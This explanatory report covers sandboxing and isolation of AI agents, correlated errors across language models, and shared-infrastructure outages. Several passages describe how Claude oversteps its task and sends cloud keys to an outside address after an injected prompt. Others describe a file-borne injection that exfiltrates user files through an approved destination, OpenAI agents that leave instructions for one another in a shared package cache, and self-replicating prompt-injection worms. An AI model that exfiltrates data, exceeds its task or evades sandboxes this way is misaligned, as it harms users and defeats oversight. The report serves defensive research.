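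Short-lived credentials are passwords or access keys that expire soon after the agent finishes and allow only what the task requires. Anyone who steals one has little time to use it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about sandboxes, describes a stronger version in which the agent never holds the real key. It gets a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox swaps in the key when a request goes to an approved destination. The agent can still misuse the key at that destination, but it can't take the key elsewhere. Agents still share the system that issues the credentials.

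The outermost layer is a separate account or tenant, meaning one customer's own area within a provider's service. The retailer could give the accounts agent a cloud account with its own data, administrators and spending limit, so that a mistake in the web shop's account would not delete the ledger. The web shop still has to send orders to the accounts agent, and both accounts depend on the same cloud provider and often on the same login system.

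None of these layers protects the retailer from a flaw in the model that all three of its agents share.

### Three products with different walls

In May 2026, Anthropic explained how it contains Claude in three products. The damage Claude could do had grown quickly. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but by May that access was routine. In April, Anthropic had decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its potential damage was too great.

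| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What a failure there can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | That container, for one session | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's computer | It can change the project folder and read more widely | Relies on users who understand commands |
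| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders and services the user has connected | Slower to start and hidden from security software |

Claude can write and run code in Claude.ai. This code runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company mainly had to protect the servers from the code and customers from one another. Anthropic uses gVisor, a program that sits between a container and the server's kernel, so the containers share less than they normally would.

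Claude Code, a tool for programmers, could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this began within weeks. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

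The company then added a process sandbox. Claude could work freely inside the project folder, with the network off by default, and the number of permission requests fell by 84%. This figure does not measure safety, and Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

Experienced users let Claude act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. A programmer can supervise one agent this way, but supervising ten would be much harder.

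Anthropic has since added an automatic mode, in which a second model checks whether commands are safe. It misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The company recommends using it inside a sandbox, not in place of one. Willison reports that in a few of an outside researcher's test runs, the automatic mode allowed a harmful program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

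Cowork is for general office work, and most of its users can't be expected to judge a technical command. Anthropic therefore runs it in a virtual machine, whose fixed boundary doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Claude can access only the folders the user shares, and the user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which instead gets a token for that session alone. The token can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access.

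In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working product and no agent to help repair it. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside, so that only the code Claude runs stayed inside. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some had to work with other programs on the user's computer.

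Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the loop minimal, since the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. The change to the tools weakens security more, because they now run like any other software on the computer and administrators must decide which ones to trust. Each change had a sensible purpose, as did most of the beams Londoners set into their party walls.

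### What held and what failed

The standard isolation software, including the hypervisors and gVisor, held in all three products. The failures were in parts that Anthropic had built around it. For example, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts working there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait to read the folder's settings until the user agrees.

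Cowork's list of permitted destinations had a more serious flaw. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outsider showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The barrier did not block the transfer because the address was approved.

Anthropic used to think of the list as a set of safe places, but now treats each entry as permission to use everything the place offers, including file storage for strangers. The repaired version passes a request to the company's service only if the request carries that virtual machine's own session token.

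Every copy of Cowork presumably had the same gap, because the copies share one design. That made the wall itself a possible common cause of failure. An attacker who found the gap first could have used it against many customers, even though their virtual machines were properly separated from one another. But the shared design also meant that a single repair could close the gap for everyone.

In February 2026 Anthropic ran a test on its own staff. A researcher persuaded an employee by email to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for suspicious instructions were little help, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls on Claude's environment could have stopped this, by keeping the keys out of its reach or blocking the address.

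The follow-up created a new risk. Staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. Staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. One message could have reached all of those agents, even though nobody had linked them on purpose.

Willison describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, which displays small web programs in a sandboxed frame inside the ChatGPT page. The browser's own isolation worked, but researchers found that the surrounding page accepted messages it should have rejected, which could have exposed a user's private data. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

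The standard parts may have held only because attackers found the newer parts easier to break and stopped there. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's lesson therefore applies more safely to an agent that sorts invoices than to one that can search for flaws in the hypervisor.

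Isolation also hid Claude's activity from security staff. Companies often run security software on staff computers, but a Cowork virtual machine looks like one closed program to that software. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. The delay may not matter much if a failure stays in one folder, but a failure spreading through a shared service could get too far for staff to stop it.

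### The case for a strict box

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that the right way to control an agent's actions is a strict limit outside the agent. Companies want agents because agents can work around unexpected problems on their own, but that flexibility makes it hard to guarantee what agents will do. In Brooker's design, the agent can reach the outside world only through one gateway, where ordinary software applies fixed rules about which tools the agent has and how it may use them.

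Figures from an Anthropic test support this reasoning. Single prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%. A hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time, so the increase is roughly what we would expect from repetition alone. Repeating an attack does not improve its chance of getting past a fixed rule, provided the rule is written correctly and the gateway is the only exit.

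Brooker's main example fits the retailer well. If the gateway allows only one refund per order and never more than the price paid, no prompt injection can push a refund above that. Total losses may still be large, however. Suppose the retailer has 5,000 recent orders averaging £60 each. A false policy of refunds without returns could cost it up to £300,000 without breaking either rule. Capping total refunds at £2,000 a day would limit the loss much more tightly, but on a busy day it would also delay refunds to honest customers.

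The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do once it gets there. In its example, the rules limited which service a gym's agent could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Brooker's gateway could enforce both kinds of rule, but someone still has to think of the rules about what an agent may do. Brooker concedes that most existing permission systems can't express all the rules an operator might want, or combine them well across tools.

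Brooker works on the Amazon products that the essay recommends for providing this kind of box, but the argument for fixed limits doesn't depend on them. Willison reached a similar view after seeing lists of supposedly safe commands fail in other companies' agents. The larger gap is that Brooker leaves memory and multi-agent systems for later essays. A gateway can check that the customer service agent is allowed to write to the document store, but it cannot easily verify that the refund policy being written there is true.

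### Isolation as a principle of design

Jing and colleagues start from that gap. They argue that prompt injection, misuse of tools and corrupted memory look like separate problems but often arise in the same way, when something crosses a boundary and gains more authority than it should have. They want designers to specify how much trust and authority, and which abilities and stored information, each connection may carry. In their account, crossing a boundary is harmless in itself. A failure begins at the first connection whose limits are exceeded, and anything that goes wrong later in the chain counts as spread.

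At the retailer, the customer service agent could be allowed to save notes on individual cases, while only a manager could save a policy. The accounts agent would then receive the invented refund rule labelled as a note. The label alone might not help, since a language model could still treat the note as policy. The payment software would have to refuse any payment based on a rule that no manager had approved.

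The survey covers work available up to June 2026 and finds that research on these boundaries has developed unevenly. Researchers have fairly mature benchmarks for attacks that arrive through the user or through outside content such as web pages. They have worked less systematically on checking an agent's decisions before they take effect, isolating agents from each other, repairing saved information after a failure, and tracing a failure across several boundaries.

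A mature benchmark measures how often an attack succeeds, but it doesn't imply a mature defence. The less developed areas matter most for separate deployments. An operator can test how well one agent resists a malicious web page, but has much less evidence for estimating how far the damage would spread after that agent fails.

Jing and colleagues recommend tests that record where a failure first crossed a boundary, where it went next and what damage it eventually did. The tests should also measure how much useful work the defences prevent. It is also important to check whether a label showing where information came from survives when an agent summarises it. For example, the accounts agent's summary might turn "the customer service agent suggested" into "company policy allows", which would remove the boundary between the two agents without anyone deciding to remove it.

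Designing everything around isolation is difficult mainly because the rules have to be precise and the material is ordinary language. A single sentence in an email can contain a fact, a request and a false claim of authority. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks settled definitions of authority, trust and privilege that work across a whole chain of tasks. Their principle is therefore more useful today for finding weaknesses in a design than for proving that it is safe.

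### Containing a network instead of a box

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, doubt that anyone can contain an agent by looking only at that agent. An agent inherits the connections of the systems it works in, and its normal actions may include messaging other agents. It could persuade one of them to do something harmful without leaving its own sandbox. The article came out of a three-day workshop with thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026.

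Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has passed on. If a customer withdraws permission halfway through a task, a second agent may carry on because nobody told it, and other companies may already have stored the customer's data. Proposed remedies include antivirus-style software that watches for misbehaving agents, firewalls that check what agents send and receive, and supervision shared between organisations. Jenkins and colleagues judge that none of these is mature enough to use with confidence. Their judgement comes from a workshop rather than from measurement, but it fits the gaps in the survey.

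The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) after several companies' agents had reached outside systems during tests that year. He points to an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a package cache, a store of software that all of them used. The instructions changed the behavior of the agents that read them.

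Green worries that email, workplace chat and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents as the cache did at OpenAI. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that instructions that can take over an agent, together with an agent that will pass them on, are "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine.

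This is a strong argument against relying on sandboxes alone, because it holds even if every sandbox is strong. The cache connected agents that their operator considered separate, much as a shared document store made 1,000 deployments neighbours in the earlier calculation. Stronger sandboxes would have done little about messages left in a cache that every sandbox allowed its agent to use.

One good reply is that the worm remains a prediction. Green notes that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test. Another comes from the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes. Ptacek thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way with the right software around it, and that the escape surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.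 If he is right, the incident is stronger evidence that OpenAI's sandboxes were weak than that walls can't contain agents.

Neither reply refutes Green's central point. An operator could have stopped agents from using the cache as a message board by letting them read from it but not write to it, the kind of fixed rule Brooker recommends. That rule wouldn't work for email, because an agent that can't write emails can't use them to answer customers. A strict box is therefore enough for an agent whose output no one else's agents read. For other agents, the box limits what each can do after being misled, but operators need another safeguard to limit how many are misled.

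### Delegation, and agents that belong to somebody else

Much of the official advice on that second problem concerns delegation, in which one agent hands part of its task to another. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, warn that agents tend to assume requests from other agents are authorised. Suppose the retailer's customer service agent can refund up to £100, while the accounts agent can pay suppliers up to £10,000. If the customer service agent can get a payment just by asking the accounts agent, its limit is effectively £10,000.

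The remedy is to pass on less authority at each step and to check every sensitive action against the permissions that apply at that moment. The accounts agent would then treat a request from customer service as carrying authority for at most £100. CoSAI also recommends that delegated authority should narrow and never expand. Neither measure depends on whether the agent making the request is honest, mistaken or under an attacker's control.

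Agents can also start other agents, which may keep running after the first one stops. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down everything it started, with a time limit in case the signal fails to arrive. They also suggest caps on how many agents can run at once. If each agent can start four others and delegation can go three levels deep, one task can involve up to 85 agents (1 + 4 + 16 + 64), compared with at most five if delegation stops at one level. Some commercial services already limit both the depth of delegation and the number of agents in a session.

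Each of these controls assumes that one organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from two harder ones: several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and the open internet, which has no such rules. A company can be in one of the harder situations without realising it. The retailer governs its own three agents, but a customer may be using their own agent to write the complaint about the mixer.

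When agents from two organisations deal with each other, neither organisation can inspect or shut down the other's agents. A retailer, for example, may not know which model its supplier uses. If both use the same one, a single bad update could make the retailer pay the wrong amount and the supplier fail to notice. The retailer can't reduce that risk by using a second model unless it knows what its partners run, and Reid and colleagues point out that it can find out only if its agreements with them require disclosure.

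An agreement could also define words such as "deadline" and "authorised", which two companies' agents may interpret differently even when they fill in the same form. Partners could test their systems together with one deliberately compromised agent, and attach a record of origin to the information they exchange. They could also agree on a period for cancelling large transactions, because a company can't reverse a payment by itself once another company has received it.

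In the open case, nobody can enforce an agreement, so the default is to distrust every unknown agent, contain each exchange and verify whatever can be verified. This protects the retailer, but an honest customer's agent gets the same treatment as an attacker's.

Reid and colleagues present these measures as options. Many have a long record in banking or ordinary computer security, but there is little evidence of how well they work between agents. This is partly because companies worry about their reputations and don't disclose failures that stayed inside the business.

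## Experiments on shared errors and on failures passed between agents

In an experiment, researchers can cause failures on purpose and count what follows. Most of the experiments described here study common causes by measuring how often separate models make the same mistake when nothing passes between them. Far fewer track a mistake as it passes from one agent to the next.

### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

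Before language models existed, some engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, and all the versions run and take a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently, so that when one is wrong the others outvote it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 journal article, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million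 inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

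The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, which are when the angle at one of them is 0 degrees and when it is 180. Students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected during an earlier experiment.

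The programs ran separately and could not affect each other, as if each had a perfect wall around it. Their failures still coincided ten times as often as expected by chance.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They also pointed out that voting could still be useful, though it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

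### The same test with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed on a million inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these cases came from a single mistake. The task needed the smallest circle that contains three points, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

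Using a different product reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same product failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different products. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either.

Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131 when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. But one very bad program had caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single programs would have averaged about 173. The groups that failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, almost exactly the number affected by the shared mistake. Voting therefore removed errors made by a single program but did little about an error that many programs shared.

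Each agent worked alone from the specification, and none read another's code. Like the original, the experiment measures common causes and leaves out spread.

### Wrong answers that models share

Language models answer many of the same test questions, so researchers can compare their mistakes on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. Among 349 models on a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

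In one striking case, a model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying both models would have given a company almost no variety.

They also simulated employers using language models to choose a quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers choosing independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was necessarily an error.

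Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair of models, they used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted.

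Specialist tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on real patients' cases. In nine of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven picked the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. The cases were unusual ones on which such systems tend to fail, so the results probably overstate how often the systems would agree on a wrong plan in ordinary practice.

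Some of the apparent agreement between models can come from the marking, because a wrong answer key makes every model that answers correctly seem to fail. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered 41 questions. Under the first marking scheme, the correlation between their results was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. After a provisional review of the marking, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the share of missed questions that a majority of the models had missed fell from 47% to 14%.

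*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These correlations are weaker evidence of a common cause than two models choosing the same false answer, because two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make the same "error" if it does not happen, even if they share no flaw.

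Models may also fail together because a question is hard. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that, for 42% of 2,005 cancer-care items, none of nine models gave a correct answer. This need not mean that the models share a false belief, but the reason matters less to someone relying on one of them, because asking the other eight would not have helped on those items.

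### From copies to competing suppliers

Copies of one model are the extreme case, because they have the same training and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. They differ only in what each has been given to read and in the randomness of how each picks its next word.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured error correlations using four small models. Each question had one true and one false answer. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

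A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent models. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 1.4. However many copies a company adds, the total never exceeds 1/0.68, or about 1.5. In practice, groups of five to 40 copies of one model were no more accurate than a single copy.

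Switching to a different model clearly helps, but it is less clear that the model needs to come from another company. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better, a job that AI companies often give to models during training. They compared three Google Gemini models with three from competing suppliers (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), and also tested several small models that anyone can download.

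| Group | Number of models | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 | Begin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Different small models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
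| All six large models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

The copies and the judges answered different questions, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. Among the large models, pairs from different suppliers had an average correlation of 0.42 and pairs of Gemini models had 0.40, so the supplier made almost no difference. Hard questions were not an obvious explanation either, because adjusting for how difficult the small models had found each question barely changed the result.

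Other studies have found similar results. In the question sets that Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Models with similar accuracy also tended to share more errors, especially the best models. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

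Strong models can share a larger part of their errors than weak ones and still fail together less often, because they make far fewer errors. The three competing models in the table were right about 92% of the time. From that and the correlation between their errors, we can work out that two of them are wrong together on about 5% of questions. For the small models, which were right about 66% of the time, the figure is about 16%. Replacing the strong models with weaker ones just to get more variety could easily increase the number of joint failures.

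Mixing large and small models does more to avoid shared errors, since a large model and a small one had an error correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed group of eleven was right on 91.5% of questions by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three competing large models.

A company could instead choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou used file compression to measure the similarity of models' open-ended writing. If a compression program can make one model's answer shorter by using another's, the two answers share patterns. The researchers then checked which pairs of models shared wrong answers on unrelated tests. After correcting for tempting wrong options, the most different pairs shared about half as many excess errors as the most similar pairs. Comparing only the meaning of the models' writing did not predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools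 or memory, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a working system safer.

### Why models come to err alike

Training on the same public text is an obvious cause of shared errors. Begin and colleagues found another in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models rate highly. They compared models before and after this step, and in one family the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger one.

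Hossain and colleagues gave three different models a related kind of training, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This seems to conflict with the result from Begin and colleagues, but Hossain and colleagues mainly compared different models, while Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model. Both results can be true if this training makes each model more consistent with itself without making different models alike. That would make copies worse backups for one another but would not weaken the case for using a second model.

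Companies can also make copies differ without buying another model. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Making their word choices more random had a similar effect but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

Nearly all of these experiments give every model the same question. The retailer's three agents do different jobs, so on an ordinary day their errors should coincide much less often than a correlation of 0.68 suggests. The high figure matters when the same input reaches all three, such as a false policy in the shared document store or a malicious email sent to each. Shared causes would then probably account for far more than the tenth of failures assumed in the earlier probability model.

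### Instructions that copy themselves

Two demonstrations from 2024 made researchers take the spread of failures among agents seriously. *Agent Smith* (2024) studied agents that can read images as well as text. According to its title, a single image could make one million of them ignore their safety rules "exponentially fast". Spread can be exponential because affected agents go on to affect others. If each affected agent reached one new agent in every round of conversation, the number affected would double each round, growing from one to just over a million in 20 rounds.

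*Prompt Infection* (2024) studied prompt injections that instruct an agent to pass them on. These self-copying injections worked better than ordinary ones in most of the situations tested, and could lead to data theft, harmful actions or system failure. Simulated societies of agents were also vulnerable, especially when agents retrieved past messages from an unsecured memory system.

The experiments also tested a defence that labels text as coming from another agent. Combined with other ways of marking and guarding instructions, it significantly reduced the success of the attacks. The label gives the receiving agent a reason not to obey the message but, unlike a wall, doesn't stop the message from arriving.

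Both demonstrations used older models, from 2024 or earlier, and *Prompt Infection* mostly covered simple arrangements of agents. Its conclusion that the problem extends to complex systems was a prediction. The incident at OpenAI described earlier, in which sandboxed agents left instructions for each other in a package cache, is more recent evidence that agents can influence one another through a shared service. But it happened by accident, so there was no comparison group of agents without the cache.

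Later studies have looked at other kinds of spread. Jing and colleagues describe a 2025 study, CORBA, in which a harmful pattern passes through a network and stops the agents from coordinating. In another study, from 2026, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and exploits it later. Saved memories make recovery harder because restarting the agents does not remove the corrupted entry.

Agents also pass on errors without any attacker. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a dataset that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, with more than 1,600 records of agents working together in seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types, including poor checking of results, which let errors travel along a chain of agents. Records like these show that errors spread, but not how many errors a better boundary would have stopped.

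### Which shapes let an error through

Engineers can connect the same agents in several ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub, one agent hands out tasks and collects the results. In a shared pool, all the agents read and write the same data. A decentralised group has no central agent, and each agent may talk to a few others or to all of them.

Jing and colleagues conclude from several studies that the network's shape and memory sharing between agents determine how quickly a harmful message spreads and how hard it is to contain. To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are ten agents and each link has a 20% chance of passing on an error.

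| Arrangement | Where the error starts | Average number of agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent | 1.25 |
| Ring, where each agent talks to two neighbours | Any agent | 1.5 |
| Hub | An outer agent | 1.5 |
| Hub | The central agent | 2.8 |
| Shared pool, or everyone talks to everyone | Any agent | 6.8 |

Links pass on errors at the same rate in every row, so the differences come only from the shape of the network. A hub is the most uneven arrangement because it contains an error by an outer agent quite well, but an error by the central agent can spread directly to all the others.

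In real systems, errors would pass through some links more often than others. An agent in a chain often sees only the previous agent's work. If each agent accepts an error from the one before it 90% of the time, a mistake by the first of ten agents reaches 6.5 of them on average, about as many as in the shared pool. An agent that reads from a shared pool might see a correct note beside the false one and notice the conflict. The calculation ignores these effects, so experiments would have to measure how much they matter.

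Begin and colleagues asked a group of ten AI agents to choose between a true and a false answer, and told some of them to mislead the rest. Each agent was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. In one version, the agents debated and read each other's arguments. In the other, they traded in a simulated market and saw only a price that moved as others bet. An agent working alone was right 70% of the time.

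| Misleading agents out of ten | Debate correct | Market correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 59.2% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 9 | 44.0% | 59.6% |

Agents can convey much less through a price than through an argument. The market did better than debate when nearly all the agents were misleading. Debate did better when most were honest, apparently because good arguments can spread as well as bad ones. Only the last row shows a difference clearly larger than the margin of error. A company faces roughly the same choice between market and debate when it decides whether its agents may exchange free text or only numbers and fixed forms.

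The comparison does not directly test walls, because the two versions reached decisions in different ways, and accurate traders gained more money to bet with as the market went on. The results also describe the group's answer, not how many honest agents changed their minds. With nine misleading agents, a debate could end in a wrong answer even if the one honest agent was never persuaded.

### Checks between agents

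A check at each link should make errors less likely to pass. Results so far are mixed and depend heavily on the checker.

Self-checking did worst. When Begin and colleagues let a single agent revise its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. An agent with a false belief is likely to still hold it when reviewing its own work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends this concern to software companies that use similar models to write a program, defend it and test it. If the first model overlooks a weakness, the other two may overlook it too.

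A checker from another family of models isn't necessarily better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) tested fact-checking systems in which some models proposed verdicts and another audited them. Replacing an auditor from the Qwen family with one from the Gemma family did not reduce the share of incorrect results. The most useful pairing combined a model that tended to avoid firm verdicts with a more decisive one. The experiment covered just six arrangements, so this is only a hint about what to look for.

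Xing and Lin propose checkpoints that send work to a person when an agent's confidence falls below a threshold. The medical systems in *ClinEdge* suggest a weakness in this plan. In the cases they failed, none expressed uncertainty, asked for a better image or declined to answer. A checkpoint that relied on the systems' stated confidence would have missed all of those failures.

Checks based on fixed facts, such as whether a manager approved a refund rule, should do better than checks by a second model because they don't depend on any model's output. But none of these experiments compared the two.

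### The experiment that is mostly missing

Few experiments vary the wall. Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, and most studies of shared errors kept the programs or models completely separate. These studies can show that walls don't prevent common-cause failures, but not how well walls stop failures from spreading. The demonstrations of failures spreading mostly left the agents free to communicate.

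Some defences partition what agents share. Jing and colleagues mention AgentSafe, which organises data in a hierarchy so that less of it crosses unsafely between agents. They suspect that dividing memory and limiting privileges will stay effective longer than filters that look for bad messages. This has not yet been measured, but it is reasonable, because an attacker may get past a filter by rewording a message, and rewording doesn't help if there is no connection to send it through.

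A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could give three groups of ten agents the retailer's ordinary work and plant one false refund policy in the notes of the first agent in each group. One group would share a document store that every agent could read and write, another would have a separate store for each agent, and the third would share a store in which only a manager could save policies. The researchers would count how many agents acted on the false policy and measure how much of the real work each group finished. Running every group once with copies of one model and once with several models would also separate the effect of the walls from the effect of using different models.

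## Recorded outages and incidents in which separate systems failed together

Accidents sometimes show how many systems fail when a service they share has a fault. No company would deliberately run that test on a service that thousands of others depend on. Two of the largest recent accidents involved bugs in ordinary software and no misbehaving AI agents, which makes the effect of the walls easier to see.

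### One update and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected, and reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, going by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows machines with the software were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

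An airline and a hospital have separate networks, staff and passwords, but this separation did not protect them from CrowdStrike's faulty update, because the failure did not spread from one to the other. Each had allowed CrowdStrike to update the security software on its machines to keep up with new attacks, and the faulty file arrived by the same route as the working ones.

Separation by operating system did help. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* confirms that they were not affected. A hospital with half its machines on Linux would have kept that half running. This is good evidence for using two different operating systems, but only as protection against faults they do not share.

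The 8.5 million devices were under 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large, probably because organisations that buy security software tend to install it on all their machines, so their spares fail along with the machines in use.

A company can also separate its machines by updating them at different times. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed, assuming somebody noticed and stopped the remaining updates. The retailer could similarly give a new version of its language model to the customer service agent a week before the other two.

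### Fifteen hours of trouble at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software services to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs in its northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service that many of them used. InfoQ (2025) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages the database's network addresses. Other AWS services relied on the same database, so customers also had trouble starting new virtual servers.

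The AWS outage lasted over 15 hours and affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* cites more than 17 million reports of problems with services from 3,500 organisations. The number of organisations is probably the better measure of the outage's extent, because one person may file several reports while others file none.

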